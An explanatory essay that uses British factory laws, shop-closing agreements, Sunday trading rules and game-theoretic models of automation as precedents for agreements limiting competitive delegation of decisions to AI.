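# Labor standards, factory laws and trade rules as precedents for limiting competitive delegation to AI

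## Why could employers not keep better standards alone, and why does the question return with AI?

A labor standard is a minimum condition of work, such as a limit on hours or a minimum age, that applies to every employer it covers. Legislatures wrote the first modern ones for factories in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth, governments put them into treaties, many under the International Labour Organization (ILO), which governments, employers and workers have run together since 1919. Some governments also tied labor standards to trade. Most of those calling for the rules were workers and reformers, but some employers wanted them too. These employers complained that they could not afford to treat workers better on their own, because a rival who worked people longer or hired children would undersell them.

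Writers on AI now describe a similar problem, competitive delegation. A company may prefer that people keep making its important decisions but hand those decisions to AI systems anyway, because a rival that did so first would gain an advantage. States may face the same pressure. If this pressure works the way it did with the long working day, the record of labor rules, including their failures, is evidence about which agreements to limit delegation might last.

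### Two mills

Take two cotton mills that sell the same cloth in the same town. Both run twelve hours a day, and both owners would rather run ten. The hands tire and spoil work late in the day, and since the town buys only so much cloth, the extra two hours mostly push the price down. But an owner who shortens hours alone still pays the full rent and the full cost of the engine, now spread over less cloth, and the customers he cannot supply go to the mill across the river. With invented figures, an owner's weekly profit looks like this:

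| The owner runs | Rival runs ten hours | Rival runs twelve hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ten hours | £50 | £25 |
| Twelve hours | £60 | £40 |

Whichever hours the other mill runs, an owner earns more by running twelve. So both mills run twelve and earn £40, although both would earn £50 at ten. Talking does not help much, because each owner can sincerely agree that ten hours is better and still earn more by running twelve. The temptation does not fade as more mills adopt shorter hours. If nineteen of a town's twenty mills stop after ten hours, the twentieth gets all the late trade.

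A law that binds both mills changes this without requiring a sacrifice from either owner, because it limits his rival's hours as well as his own. Britain's factory laws are the best-known attempt. But any such law has a limited reach. A mill in the next county or country may be a holdout, a firm or state that stays outside an agreement and may profit from the restraint of those inside it. An owner may also keep his mill to ten hours and send the unfinished work to cottages that no inspector visits. This is leakage, the movement of a restricted practice to places, firms or forms of work that the rule does not cover. And if counties or countries relax their own rules to keep mills from leaving, the result is a race to the bottom, in which competitors lower standards because each fears losing business to someone with lower ones. How often countries have done this is an empirical question, and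 fear of it has at times influenced politics more than actual cases have.

However, an owner who would run twelve hours with or without a law has every reason to say that competition forces him to, and to an outsider he looks the same as an owner whom competition does force.

### Human oversight as a cost

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI puts firms and governments in the position of the mill owners. The title refers to the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI. The paper observes that economies have served people tolerably well because they depend on people. Wages account for about 60% of US output, and consumer spending for about 70%. If AI systems become better than people at most cognitive work, that dependence weakens.

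AI systems would make investment and supply decisions faster and eventually better than managers do, and a firm can copy a system for the price of the computing. A company that insists on strict human oversight would then fall behind companies willing to cede control, possibly until it could not compete at all. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same pressure on states, where a government that relies on people for defense or economic planning risks losing ground to one that does not. They also note that human work comes with minimum wages, safety rules, social security contributions and income tax, while AI systems carry few equivalent costs. Existing labor standards therefore make human work more expensive relative to AI, which matters for anyone who hopes to borrow from labor law.

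Building AI that does what its owner intends would not automatically solve the problem. In a competitive market, the owner intends to stay in business, and an obedient system pursues that goal more effectively than a disobedient one. If staying in business requires handing over another layer of decisions, obedience does nothing to stop the handover. Mill owners likewise faced competitive pressure even when their foremen followed orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the whole arrangement can drift away from human interests while each AI system correctly follows its goals.

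One reasonable reply is that owners with obedient and capable AI could ask it what is coming and how to respond, and it might help them negotiate an agreement and check that others kept it. *Gradual Disempowerment* itself lists AI delegates and better tools for collective bargaining among possible remedies. But this reply assumes that the help arrives before firms have handed their decisions to AI. A sceptic can also say that AI-run companies would still pay their shareholders, so power would concentrate among some people without leaving human hands. This reply has force too, but it bears more on who loses than on whether the competitive pressure exists. The central claim about firms is a forecast from incentives. It depends on AI judgment becoming better than supervised judgment across most of a business, and supervised firms could win wherever human review still catches expensive mistakes.

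Organizations also delegate for reasons other than rivalry. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, suggests that they will hand over the decisions they quarrel about most, such as how to trade safety against speed, because a system whose vendor has already ruled out some options replaces internal negotiation with a technical output. Over time the organization may lose the ability to settle such quarrels itself, which would make the decisions harder to take back. This is a conjecture in the paper's closing remarks. If it is right, some delegation would continue even under an agreement that removed all competitive pressure.

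### A model of the trap

The most explicit mathematical version concerns layoffs. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) ask why firms would keep replacing workers with AI if everyone could see that unemployed workers buy less. The underlying idea is old, and Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I.*, reads the model as Marx's account of coercive competition "put in the language of conventional economics". Putting it in that language makes it possible to say how large the problem is and what would fix it.

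The model has N identical firms. Each chooses what share of its tasks to give to AI, and each automated task removes one worker. Automating a task saves the firm s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. It also costs the industry ℓ in sales, because the worker who lost the job spends less. The firms share the industry's sales equally, so the firm that automated bears only ℓ/N of that loss and its rivals bear the rest. A friction, k, makes each successive task harder to automate than the one before.

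A firm automates until the saving from the next task, s, equals its own share of the lost sales, ℓ/N, plus the friction, which rises with the automation rate in proportion to k. This gives an automation rate of (s − ℓ/N)/k. If all N firms decided together, they would count all the lost sales, ℓ, and choose (s − ℓ)/k, which is lower whenever there is more than one firm.

Suppose the wage is 1. With the paper's illustrative values, AI does a task for 0.30, so s is 0.70. Workers spend half their income on the industry's goods and recover 30% of lost wages from new jobs or transfers, so ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35. Suppose also that k is 1 and there are five firms. A firm acting alone takes into account only its one-fifth share of ℓ, or 0.07, so it automates 0.70 − 0.07, or 63% of its tasks. If the firms decided together, they would take all of ℓ into account and automate 0.70 − 0.35, or 35%.

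Putting these rates into the paper's profit formula gives a table with the same structure as the one for the mills. The entries were calculated separately and are not reported by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas. Each entry is a firm's gain per job, as a fraction of one wage, compared with a world where nobody automates.

| The firm automates | Four rivals at 35% | Four rivals at 63% |
|---|---|---|
| 35% of tasks | 0.061 | −0.017 |
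| 63% of tasks | 0.100 | 0.022 |

Again, the lower row is the better choice in both columns, yet everyone ends up worse off than under mutual restraint. The problem grows with the number of competitors. A monopolist would choose 35% without any outside pressure, since it bears all the lost sales itself, while firms in a very crowded market would choose 70%.

The basic model differs from the case of the mills because a firm that holds back loses no customers to its rivals. It forgoes the savings from automation and still suffers the slump that the other firms cause. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add competition for customers in an extension where AI also produces more per task than a person. Each firm then automates further to take market share, but the gains cancel because all of them do it. Better AI therefore widens the gap in this model between how much firms automate and how much they would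 jointly choose to.

They propose taxing each automated task by an amount equal to the harm that automating it does to other firms. A universal basic income or a tax on profits would not change the automation rate, because neither alters the gain from automating one more task. The March 2026 abstract says that "only" such a tax can eliminate the problem, but the version Ganz quotes in August says merely that it can.

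### What a penalty has to do

Suppose that instead of a tax the five firms accept a cap of 35%. What would hold them to it? The paper does not put a figure on this, so what follows is further arithmetic on its formula. At the cap, one more automated task saves 0.70, loses the firm 0.07 in sales and costs 0.35 in friction. The firm gains 0.28 of a wage. If it cares only about expected money, it will comply when

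chance of detection × penalty > gain from the breach.

If inspectors catch every breach, the fine for each task need only be slightly above 0.28 of the wage of the worker who would have done it. The fine must exceed 2.8 times that wage if they catch one breach in ten, and 28 times if they catch one in a hundred. A single flat fine must exceed the firm's gain from the whole jump from 35% to 63%, which is worth about 39 wages for a firm with 1,000 jobs. If inspectors catch one breach in ten, the flat fine must exceed about 392 wages.

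The tax that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose is also 0.28 per task in this example, because it charges the firm for exactly the harm that makes breach attractive. It needs the same information as the cap. They argue that rival firms cannot see one another's automation rates because these are internal choices, whereas a tax authority can demand payroll records and audit purchases. That seems right for layoffs. It is less reassuring for control, because payroll records can show that a clerk has gone but not whether the remaining manager decides anything or only signs what the software recommends. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which treats labor markets and AI governance as the same type of coordination failure, rates AI restraint as extremely difficult to enforce for a similar reason: the technical barriers to verification stay the same however seriously people take the risks.

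An agreement also works less well when some firms stay out. Suppose four firms make a binding agreement and a fifth does not join. The four count only the harm they do to one another, so they settle on 42%, while the holdout stays at 63%. By the same arithmetic, the holdout gains 0.081 per job, more than the 0.061 it would get if all five had joined, so each firm would prefer to be the one outside. But the four members still gain 0.044, twice what they get with no agreement. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas stress that only a coalition of every firm closes the gap completely. That is true in the model, but a partial agreement still helps considerably.

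The model may not fully apply to the loss of human control. It is about lost demand, so a bank that kept its whole staff but let software make every lending decision would change nothing in the model. The firms in the model are also the victims, so they would all earn more under a cap. The harm from lost human control might fall mostly on citizens, in which case firms would have no shared profit motive to ask for a rule and someone else would have to impose it.

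The model also describes a single round. Firms that meet year after year can sometimes keep an agreement by threatening to retaliate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that this would work here, because automation is hard to undo and breaches are hard to see, but they do not model it. The firms in the model are identical and sell in one closed industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that a tax in one country could push automation abroad, which is leakage again, and suggest coordination among countries or charges at the border. The result also depends on laid-off workers losing income. If workers recovered all of it in new jobs, ℓ would be zero and the gap would vanish. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think past experience suggests that workers would not recover it all, but they present the trap as a vulnerability, not as something already visible in profits.

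### When assurance is enough

In both tables, each party gains by breaking the standard whatever the others do, but not every competitive trap works this way. In the mill example, suppose an owner who runs twelve hours while his rival runs ten earns £45 instead of £60, perhaps because his best spinners leave for the shorter day. He now does best by matching whatever he expects his rival to do. Keeping to ten hours earns him £50 rather than £45 if his rival does the same, and running twelve earns him £40 rather than £25 if his rival runs twelve. Both mills can then be stuck at twelve hours purely because neither trusts the other to change.

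Employers need assurance, meaning good reason to believe that others will comply. A public register of hours, or an inspector who publishes what he finds, might provide enough of it without fines. But the assurance has to be strong. On these figures, an owner should risk the ten-hour day only if he thinks his rival is more than 75% likely to keep to it. If he has ten rivals, any one of whom could spoil the market, and each is independently 95% likely to comply, the chance that all of them comply is about 60%, which is below that threshold.

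A penalty can also turn the harder trap into the easier one. In the original table, an expected fine between £10 and £15 makes ten hours the better choice for an owner only if the rival also complies, so trust between the owners is enough to keep both at ten hours. Above £15, ten hours is the better choice whatever the rival does. A weak law can thus work well in a trade where most owners already comply and fail in one where few do.

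Competitive delegation could take either form. A law firm that fears liability for machine errors, and automates its advice only because its rivals charge less, would stop if it believed they would too. A trading firm may profit most from automated decisions when its rivals are waiting for human approval, so their promise to keep waiting would not restrain it. Beliefs about danger matter as well as profits. *The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that racing toward advanced AI is bad for all the racers, on the premises that catastrophic risk is large enough to outweigh even a winner-take-all prize and that the competitors act on that risk. It calls the second premise the more tenuous. A government that believes it can control the systems will see a prize in breaking an agreement, where a more frightened rival sees only danger. The rival, knowing this, will want more than a promise.

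## How did Britain's factory laws take hold, and whom did they favor?

For about thirty years, British factory law gave an honest mill owner almost no assurance that his rivals were obeying it too. An Act of 1802 limited apprentices in cotton and other mills to twelve hours a day and told county magistrates to appoint two visitors a year to inspect the mills. Another Act followed in 1819 with no better means of enforcement. Marx, in *Capital Volume One* (1867), counts five such laws between 1802 and 1833 and complains that Parliament voted no money to enforce them. Marx was hostile to the mill owners, but he took much of his detail from government inspectors' published reports. Parliament itself had conceded in the *Factories Act 1833* that owners had evaded the earlier laws, partly because no officer had the special duty of enforcing them.

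The 1833 Act applied to textile mills that ran on steam, water or other mechanical power. Owners could no longer employ children under nine. By 1836, children under thirteen could work at most nine hours a day and 48 a week. Everyone else under eighteen could work at most twelve hours a day and 69 a week, and could not work at night. The Act did not limit adults' hours. It exempted lace mills, and silk mills could still hire children under nine and employ those under thirteen for ten hours a day.

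The government appointed four inspectors for the whole United Kingdom. By law, they could enter a mill whenever it was running, question people under oath, make binding rules, order owners to keep registers, and even convict and fine them. But the inspectors' assistants had no right to enter the rooms where the machines ran. *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration* (Cawood, 2020) describes the first inspectors as patronage appointees who routinely dined and stayed with the owners they supervised. One assistant lost his post for taking mill owners' money, and another seems to have pocketed fines. Leonard Horner, the most energetic inspector, inspected 596 mills and began proceedings against 114 owners in the five weeks after he took over Lancashire in 1836.

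### Ages, relays and the public clock

Breaches of the 1833 Act were hard to detect, partly because an inspector had to know how old a child was. The Act relied on a surgeon's judgment that the child had the ordinary strength and appearance of a nine-year-old, rather than on a record of birth. Parents who needed the wages and employers who needed the labor both gained if he judged generously. By 1840 the inspectors had taken control of which doctors could issue certificates, and they later insisted that the doctors be independent. Owners could also hide children. In 1849 an inspection of the Bracewell brothers' mill at Earby found nothing wrong, but an anonymous tip from the workforce that night led a sub-inspector to under-age children in the latrines.

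Relays defeated inspection more thoroughly. The law let a mill employ young people at any time in the fifteen hours between half past five in the morning and half past eight at night, so long as none worked more than twelve hours. Parliament had expected owners to hire two sets of children, each working half the day. Many owners instead moved individuals in and out of the mill, with different starting times and mealtimes.

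A factory inspector could not tell by looking how long someone had worked that day. Suppose he found a fifteen-year-old girl at a spinning frame at eight in the evening. If she had started at half past five that morning and stopped only for meals, she had worked thirteen hours and her employer was breaking the law. If the foreman had also sent her home from ten until one, her employer was obeying it. The witnesses all depended on the owner for their wages. The encyclopedia article *Factory bill* quotes one inspector comparing the task of checking a mill's hours with that of checking a worker's: "the lights in the window will discover the one but not the other".

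In 1844 Parliament passed an Act, which Horner drafted, that counted the working day of every child and young person in a mill from when the first of them started in the morning, instead of counting each person's hours separately. Owners had to set the factory clock by a public one, such as the railway clock, give everyone their meals at the same time, and post the hours on a printed notice. An inspector who found a child or young person at work late in the evening could now check for a violation without knowing when that person had arrived, and a rival mill owner could make the same check from the road.

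The 1844 Act also put adult women under the twelve-hour limit and cut the children's day to six and a half hours. In return, Parliament granted the manufacturers' request to lower the minimum age from nine to eight, so that the mills would not run short of children.

### The fight over ten hours

Parliament then cut the limit for women and young people to ten hours, from May 1848. Many owners went back to relays, and told the inspectors openly that they would. By April 1849, 114 owners in Horner's district were working their mills by shifts, generally for thirteen and a half hours a day. James Stuart, the inspector in Scotland, allowed relays. The Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, advised the inspectors not to prosecute owners for a breach of the letter of the Act unless they had reason to think someone had actually worked too long. But relays made it almost impossible to find out whether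 anyone had. (Marx dates Grey's advice to August 1848, Cawood to a year later.)

Horner went on prosecuting, bringing ten cases in seven magistrates' divisions, but he won only one and gave up. In Stockport, a cotton spinner named Eskrigge asked his inspector to approve a relay scheme, and the inspector refused. Some months later another spinner, Robinson, came before the town's magistrates for running the identical scheme. Three of the four magistrates were cotton spinners, and Eskrigge presided. They acquitted Robinson, and Eskrigge then introduced the scheme in his own mill. In February 1850 the Court of Exchequer, one of the country's highest courts, ruled that relays were against the purpose of the 1844 Act but that its wording was too defective to stop them.

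Workers held angry meetings across Lancashire and Yorkshire, and the inspectors warned of worse to come. That August, Parliament restricted the work of women and young people to between six in the morning and six in the evening, with an hour and a half for meals, and required them to stop at two on Saturdays. This allowed ten and a half hours of work on a weekday, half an hour more than the limit workers had won in 1847. An inspectors' report of 1852 called this a compromise, in which workers accepted the extra half hour in exchange for uniform starting and stopping times. It was probably a good bargain for them, since nobody had been able to check the earlier limit and their actual working day had been longer than it allowed.

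The new window did not cover children under thirteen, so owners could use them to help adult men after the women had gone home. Returns for one day in July 1850 had already shown 257 factories doing this with 3,742 children. Parliament closed this gap in 1853. No law limited adult men's hours, but from then on most of those in the regulated mills also stopped at six because they could not run the machines alone.

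### What the fines were worth

Historians have disagreed about how well the courts enforced the laws. Peacock called the prosecutions successful in the title of a 1984 article on the years 1833 to 1855, and Bartrip replied in *Success or failure?* (1985). Cawood's cases from Lancashire suggest that enforcement there was weak. In 1837 Horner prosecuted the Ashworths of Bolton, who were known as benevolent employers. The owners sat with the magistrates in court, and the magistrates dismissed three charges and imposed the minimum fine on three others, £3 in all, with 51 shillings in costs. Horner prosecuted the firm again in 1840 and produced a letter in which Henry Ashworth admitted the offence. The magistrates acquitted the firm and fined the child's father a pound. That year a parliamentary committee rebuked the Lancashire magistrates and asked for a clause to bar mill owners from hearing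 such cases.

A conviction rate would not show how well the factory laws were enforced, because inspectors could drop the offences that magistrates would not punish. Horner, for example, stopped prosecuting relays because he kept losing. Inspectors who did this could win most of their remaining cases while evasion spread.

The size of the fines also mattered. A mill owner told an inspector in the 1850s that running ten extra minutes a day would earn him £1,000 a year, or a little over £3 per working day. The 1833 Act set most fines between £1 and £20 and allowed only one a day for each type of offence. At £1, the extra time would have been profitable even if he had been fined every working day. At £20, convictions on about one working day in six would have cancelled the gain. The figures come from different decades and the owner may have been boasting, but inspectors reported in 1856 that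 many owners made this calculation and that those who were caught often still came out ahead.

The fixed working day helped because it made violations easier to detect, without heavier fines. It did less to stop owners from extending work by small amounts. An owner who started a quarter of an hour early, stopped a quarter of an hour late and trimmed the meal breaks could gain five hours and forty minutes a week, and inspectors found it very hard to prove violations that lasted only minutes. Inspectors could also use publicity against owners, because their reports came out twice a year and newspapers across the country printed extracts.

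### Owners who asked for the law

Some owners who obeyed the Acts wanted Parliament to enforce them on everyone else. Marx reports that before 1844, manufacturers who had kept to the 1833 rules sent Parliament many petitions about the immoral competition of those who broke them. In 1850, some manufacturers complained that one law held in Yorkshire and another in Lancashire, and that a manufacturer in a large town could run relays while one in the country could not find enough workers to do so. An owner who obeyed the law had already paid for the shorter day, so stricter enforcement would cost him little more and would take away his rivals' advantage.

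The clearest request for regulation came from a trade that the Acts did not yet cover. In early 1863, 26 firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, signed a formal petition, which a government commission on child labor published and Marx later quoted. The firms deplored the evils of child labor in their trade, said that "it would not be possible to prevent them by any scheme of agreement" among manufacturers, and asked for legislation. After the commission's first report, Parliament extended the Acts to the earthenware trade.

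A pact among cotton manufacturers in Blackburn suggests why an agreement would have failed. In 1871, when raw cotton was expensive, they agreed to shorten their hours for a fixed period. According to Marx, who cites no source for the episode, the wealthier firms that both spun and wove took advantage of the reduced output to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small employers then concluded that they needed a law, so they urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised money for the campaign.

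In Blackburn, small firms wanted protection from large ones. The potters who signed the memorial may have wanted the opposite, since they ran large works and could absorb a rule that might ruin a small pottery. Economists call it "raising rivals' costs" when firms support a regulation because it burdens their competitors more than themselves. The text of the memorial does not show whether the signatories had this motive.

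### Steam against water

Marvel (1977), in *Factory Regulation*, finds this motive in the 1833 Act, which he argues favored the owners of large steam-powered mills over the owners of water-powered ones. A steam engine can run for the same hours every day, but a water wheel stops in a drought or a flood. Its owner therefore needs very long days when the river is right, and a fixed limit on hours rules them out. *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (2020), a post on the history blog Jane Takes On History, groups the Act with other laws that have both moral and commercial backers. Such laws are named after bootleggers and Baptists because both groups gain when a town bans Sunday liquor sales.

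There is decent evidence that the Act hurt water mills more than steam mills. In *Child Labor and the Factory Acts*, Nardinelli (1980) estimates from inspectors' reports that children made up about 14% of the workers in steam mills and 21% in water mills in 1835, and he treats this as a cautious estimate of the gap. Limits on children's hours would therefore have disrupted water mills more. Parliament's intended remedy, hiring a second set of children, was also easier in a town than beside a remote stream.

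On the other hand, Parliament made allowances for water mills. They could make up lost time at three hours a week, and in droughts and floods they could work young people outside the normal hours. The first allowance was small because owners had to recover lost time within six months, which limited them to at most about 78 hours. After a stoppage of two full 69-hour weeks, an owner would have permanently lost about 60 hours. Still, these clauses would be odd in an Act that steam-mill owners had written to destroy their rivals.

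Marvel's argument also doesn't easily explain why manufacturers fought the Act so hard after it passed. The Ashworths, who repeatedly appeared in court, were among the leading manufacturers of the district. Some large owners may have wanted the law while others resisted it, so the argument could still hold. But reformers had their own reasons to target water mills. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, reports that children were treated worst by far where they had to keep pace with men who worked irregularly, and that small mills and water mills were the worst in every respect. It adds that these mills were already dying out in competition with larger ones. A reformer who cared only about children could have supported the same clauses as a steam-mill owner who cared only about his rivals, and the water mills would have declined either way. Marvel is probably right about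 who bore more of the cost, but the motive behind the law is much harder to establish.

The laws may also have favored the adult men in the mills. *Who Did Protective Legislation Protect?*, a study of American states in 1880, describes the charge that men backed limits on the hours of women and children to reduce competition for their own jobs. Economists call this rent-seeking, the use of law to gain income at someone else's expense, and Anderson and Tollison offered a rent-seeking explanation of the British Acts in 1984. Skilled men did try to protect their positions. Galbi (1997), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor in the Early English Cotton Mills*, notes that in 1829 the secretary of the Manchester spinners proposed that only spinners' sons and brothers should learn to spin.

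But the Acts were poorly suited to keeping children out of the mills. When Parliament cut children's hours in 1844, it also lowered the minimum age, because it expected mills to hire more children to cover the same work. The men also had a more direct interest, since a shorter day for women and children usually meant a shorter day for the men too. In 1848 Horner and his staff questioned 10,270 adult men in 181 factories. About 70% of the workers they examined wanted ten hours, and only a tiny minority wanted the old twelve. Horner was not neutral, but many of these men had just lost a quarter of their pay and still said they preferred ten hours.

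### What the Acts changed

The Acts do not fully explain the decline of child labor in cotton mills. In a 1788 survey of 143 water mills, children made up two-thirds of the workers on powered machinery. By 1835, 43% of the workers in 982 mills were under eighteen. The two counts may use different definitions, but Galbi finds the same trend within towns: between 1816–19 and 1835, the share of workers under eighteen fell from 47% to 39% in Manchester, from 58% to 36% in Stockport and from 65% to 47% in Preston. Nardinelli points out that inspectors began enforcing the 1833 Act only after the 1835 count.

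Galbi thinks part of the explanation is that children who grew up in the mills became skilled adults, and once a town had enough of them, owners needed fewer new children. Nardinelli gives more weight to steam power, automatic spinning machinery and rising family incomes. On either account, Parliament was restricting a practice that owners had already begun to give up, which must have made the restriction easier to accept. The law may still have had an effect, because these figures count the young people in the mills, not the hours they worked, which inspectors and owners spent twenty years fighting over.

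Owners had also warned that foreign competitors would take their trade. Those who ran relays defended them as the only way to preserve Britain's industrial supremacy under a ten-hour law. But the regulated industries grew quickly from 1853, and 1860 was the cotton trade's best year to that point, even though an inspectors' report of 1855 put the Prussian factory worker's week at least ten hours longer than the English one. This growth does not prove that shorter hours did no harm, because Britain had a long head start in machinery and Parliament had recently abolished the duty on raw cotton. Workers also bore part of the cost. Owners cut wages by 10% in the slump before the ten-hour law and cut them again as hours fell, so a man on ten shillings a week could end up with seven and sixpence. Fear of foreign competition persisted after the good years and later contributed to the campaign for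 international treaties on hours.

Many other employers remained outside the Acts for a long time. Bleaching and dyeing works were covered only in 1860, lace in 1861 and pottery after the 1863 report, while most small workshops and homes remained beyond the inspectors' reach.

The silk manufacturers show how self-interest could weaken the rule. In 1833 they said that losing the right to work children ten hours a day would stop their works, and they got an exemption. In 1844 they kept part of the exemption by arguing that delicate fabric needed small fingers. Marx was still complaining about it in 1867, by which time medical inquiries had found very high death rates in the silk districts. The silk owners wanted the shorter day only for children who worked for other employers. The cotton masters who complied with the law and the Staffordshire potters asked for a rule that would also bind themselves,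 and their support helped, whatever they hoped it would do to their competitors.

Much of this support came late. In 1836, under pressure from manufacturers, the government introduced a bill to weaken the 1833 Act. The bill passed its second reading by two votes before ministers dropped it. Few owners had adjusted to shorter hours by then, so few had anything to gain from holding their rivals to them, and the law depended on workers' committees, newspapers and a few stubborn officials. By 1855, when an association of factory owners petitioned for Horner's dismissal, the law was much more secure. Grey reprimanded Horner for provoking the owners but kept him in office. Owners who had fought the Acts were soon contrasting their own mills with the trades that were still unregulated.

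## Could competing shopkeepers agree to close?

The factory laws did not cover shops, and many shopkeepers kept their assistants at work late into the evening. An Early Closing Association began campaigning in Britain for shorter hours in the early 1840s, and groups like it tried to get the shopkeepers of a town to agree on a closing time. Breaches of these agreements were easy to spot because everyone in the street could see which shops still had their lamps lit, whereas a mill owner could hide a child in the latrines. But the other shopkeepers had no way to make an offender close.

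In an 1885 letter reprinted by the Historic Ryde Society, a grocer in Ryde, on the Isle of Wight, said he stayed open until nine "in self-defence". He thought the grocers and drapers would do just as much business if they all closed at eight, and at five on one evening a week. If he was right, staying open after eight did not increase what the town spent and only affected which shops received it. A single grocer who broke an agreement to close early could then take the late trade of all the others, which would give each of them a reason to reopen. This is the harder of the two forms of the competitive trap, in which trust is not enough.

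Shopkeepers in some towns reached agreements anyway, usually modest ones. Calderdale Companion's *Half-day closing* records that drapers and other shopkeepers in Brighouse, Yorkshire, announced in 1867 that they would close at half past seven every evening except Saturday. The grocers and druggists followed that October, but only until the end of March. The Ross Gazette's *Early closing for Ross on Wye shops* reports that in 1888 the shopkeepers of Ross-on-Wye agreed to try closing at four instead of seven on Tuesdays, and that even this drew a dissenting letter.

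A shopkeeper could protect himself by signing a closing agreement only on condition that everyone else did. A New Zealand draper did this in 1873 and described the result in a letter headed *Early Closing* in the Evening Star. Some drapers never signed. He wrote that the committee had promised to release everyone if that happened but had not done so, and that he now considered himself free. The condition kept signers from being undercut, but it also let any one draper block the agreement by refusing to sign. He added that he did shut his shop and send his assistants home but kept finishing customers' orders himself, which his rivals may not have counted as closing.

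### Two-thirds of the shops

The Shop Hours Act 1904 ended the individual shopkeeper's power to block a common closing hour. A local council could fix a closing hour for all the affected shops if the occupiers of at least two-thirds of them approved. The council had to give public notice and consider objections, and the Home Office had to confirm the order. An order could apply to a single trade.

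Few councils used the power at first. In June 1905, the Home Secretary told Parliament that only Barnsley and Swansea had made orders, both for barbers and hairdressers (Hansard 1905). Barbers may have been an easy case because other kinds of shops, such as grocers, didn't offer haircuts and so couldn't take their customers when they closed.

Even hairdressers could fail to get an order. In Sunderland, 104 of the 118 people concerned signed a petition for one, as a local member of Parliament explained in Hansard (1907). In the ballot that followed, 67 voted for the order, 25 voted against and 29 did not vote. The town corporation refused to make the order because, although 73% of those who voted supported it, they were only 55% of all 121 eligible voters. The order needed 81 votes, so not voting had the same effect as voting against.

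For the weekly half-holiday, Parliament took the opposite approach in 1911. Under the clause in Hansard's *Clause 9*, shops had to close early one day a week unless the council found that a majority of a particular class of shops wanted an exemption. Shopkeepers who did not respond now counted as support for closing. With Sunderland's numbers, the 25 opponents would have fallen far short of the 61 needed for an exemption. If the council had not fixed the day, a shopkeeper could choose it, but he had to post it in the shop and could change it only once in three months. Half-day closing became general in 1912, some seventy years after the first association began asking for it. Parliament was more cautious about evenings, and the *Shops Act 1911* ended the councils' power to fix a closing hour before seven.

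### Sunday trading in Britain

Britain also restricted Sunday trading by law, and Parliament consolidated the rules in the Shops Act 1950. The law exempted some goods, but the exemptions made less sense as shops widened their range and stocked both exempt and non-exempt goods. Large do-it-yourself chains opened on Sundays anyway and fought the councils that took them to court. A bill to legalize Sunday trading failed in 1986. Trade unions, churches and some businesses supported the campaign against it.

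The *Sunday Trading Act 1994* settled the dispute in England and Wales with a compromise. Small shops could set their own Sunday hours, while large ones could open for only six. Councils could also restrict early-morning deliveries to large shops. Officials could now check a shop's size and opening hours rather than argue about what it sold. Small shops also gained several hours of Sunday trade without competition from supermarkets, which gave their owners a commercial reason to support the compromise, much as a steam-mill owner might have welcomed limits that hurt water mills.

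### Why shops may close again without a law

Relaxing a closing law does not necessarily lead to longer hours. *Why Shops Close Again* (Kosfeld 1999) uses evolutionary game theory to explain why German shop owners tended to return to their old hours after the government relaxed the limits. The theory studies how habits spread or die out depending on how well they serve the people who adopt them. A shop has no reason to open at night if no customers come, and customers have no reason to come if the shops are shut. Late opening can therefore fail even when shops and customers would both benefit from it.

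As an invented example, suppose opening late costs a shop £30 an evening and would earn it £100, before that cost, if every customer in town shopped late. Opening late is then profitable only if more than 30% of customers shop late. Suppose customers, in turn, think an evening trip is worthwhile only if more than 40% of shops are open. If 10% of shops and 10% of customers try it, the shops lose money and the customers find too few shops open, so both give up until every shop is closed in the evening. If half of each try it, both are satisfied, and others join until every shop is open. Each outcome is stable because a single shop that changed its hours would make less money.

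Lower night wages would reduce the first threshold, and more customers with daytime jobs would reduce the second. Advertising can also move a town from closed to open, because customers learn that the shops will be open without risking a wasted trip. Kosfeld gives advertising campaigns an important role for this reason.

In Ryde, by contrast, a lone grocer who stayed open could expect to do well. The difference may lie partly in what people are buying. One open shop is enough for someone who has run out of milk, but people looking for a coat may want to visit several. Clothing shops in the Netherlands fit Kosfeld's account fairly well. NL Times' *Evening shopping hours in the Netherlands decline* reports that about 40% of them stayed open until nine on the traditional weekly shopping evening in 2015, and just over 20% did so later. But online shopping could explain much of that fall.

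German food shops did open longer in a later round of deregulation. Bossler and Oberfichtner (2017), in *The employment effect of deregulating shopping hours*, used administrative data on all of the country's food shops to compare employment changes in places with and without looser weekday rules. They found that deregulation added 0.4 workers per shop, or about 4%. They also estimate that each extra hour shops actually opened per week added 0.1 workers, which implies that shops opened about four hours longer a week. The gain came from part-time jobs and from large shops, and workers already in retailing do not seem to have lost earnings. According to an earlier version of the paper, the statistical significance of the result depends on assumptions about how errors are correlated, so the 4% is less certain than the size of the dataset might suggest.

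### Poland's post offices

In Poland, the trade union Solidarity proposed a ban on Sunday trading to guarantee shop workers a day off, and the Catholic church supported it. The ban took effect in March 2018, and by 2020 it allowed unrestricted trade on only seven Sundays a year. It applied to shops where employees did the work, so an owner could still open and serve customers in person. Other exceptions included pharmacies, petrol stations and post offices.

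Many franchises of Żabka, one of the country's largest grocery chains, registered as postal agents and stayed open. The Chief Labour Inspectorate tried to stop them but lost lawsuits to store owners, according to Notes from Poland's *Government considers changes to close Sunday trading ban loophole* (2019). Żabka's competitors then faced the same choice as the grocer in Ryde. Lewiatan and Intermarché used the exemption too, and in May 2021 Polomarket decided to open dozens of its 280 stores, according to Notes from Poland's *Latest retail chain exploits loophole to evade Poland's Sunday trading ban* (2021). In all, 25 large firms used it, including Lidl, Auchan and Biedronka. A Solidarity official quoted by Wilczek called this a "mockery of Polish law".

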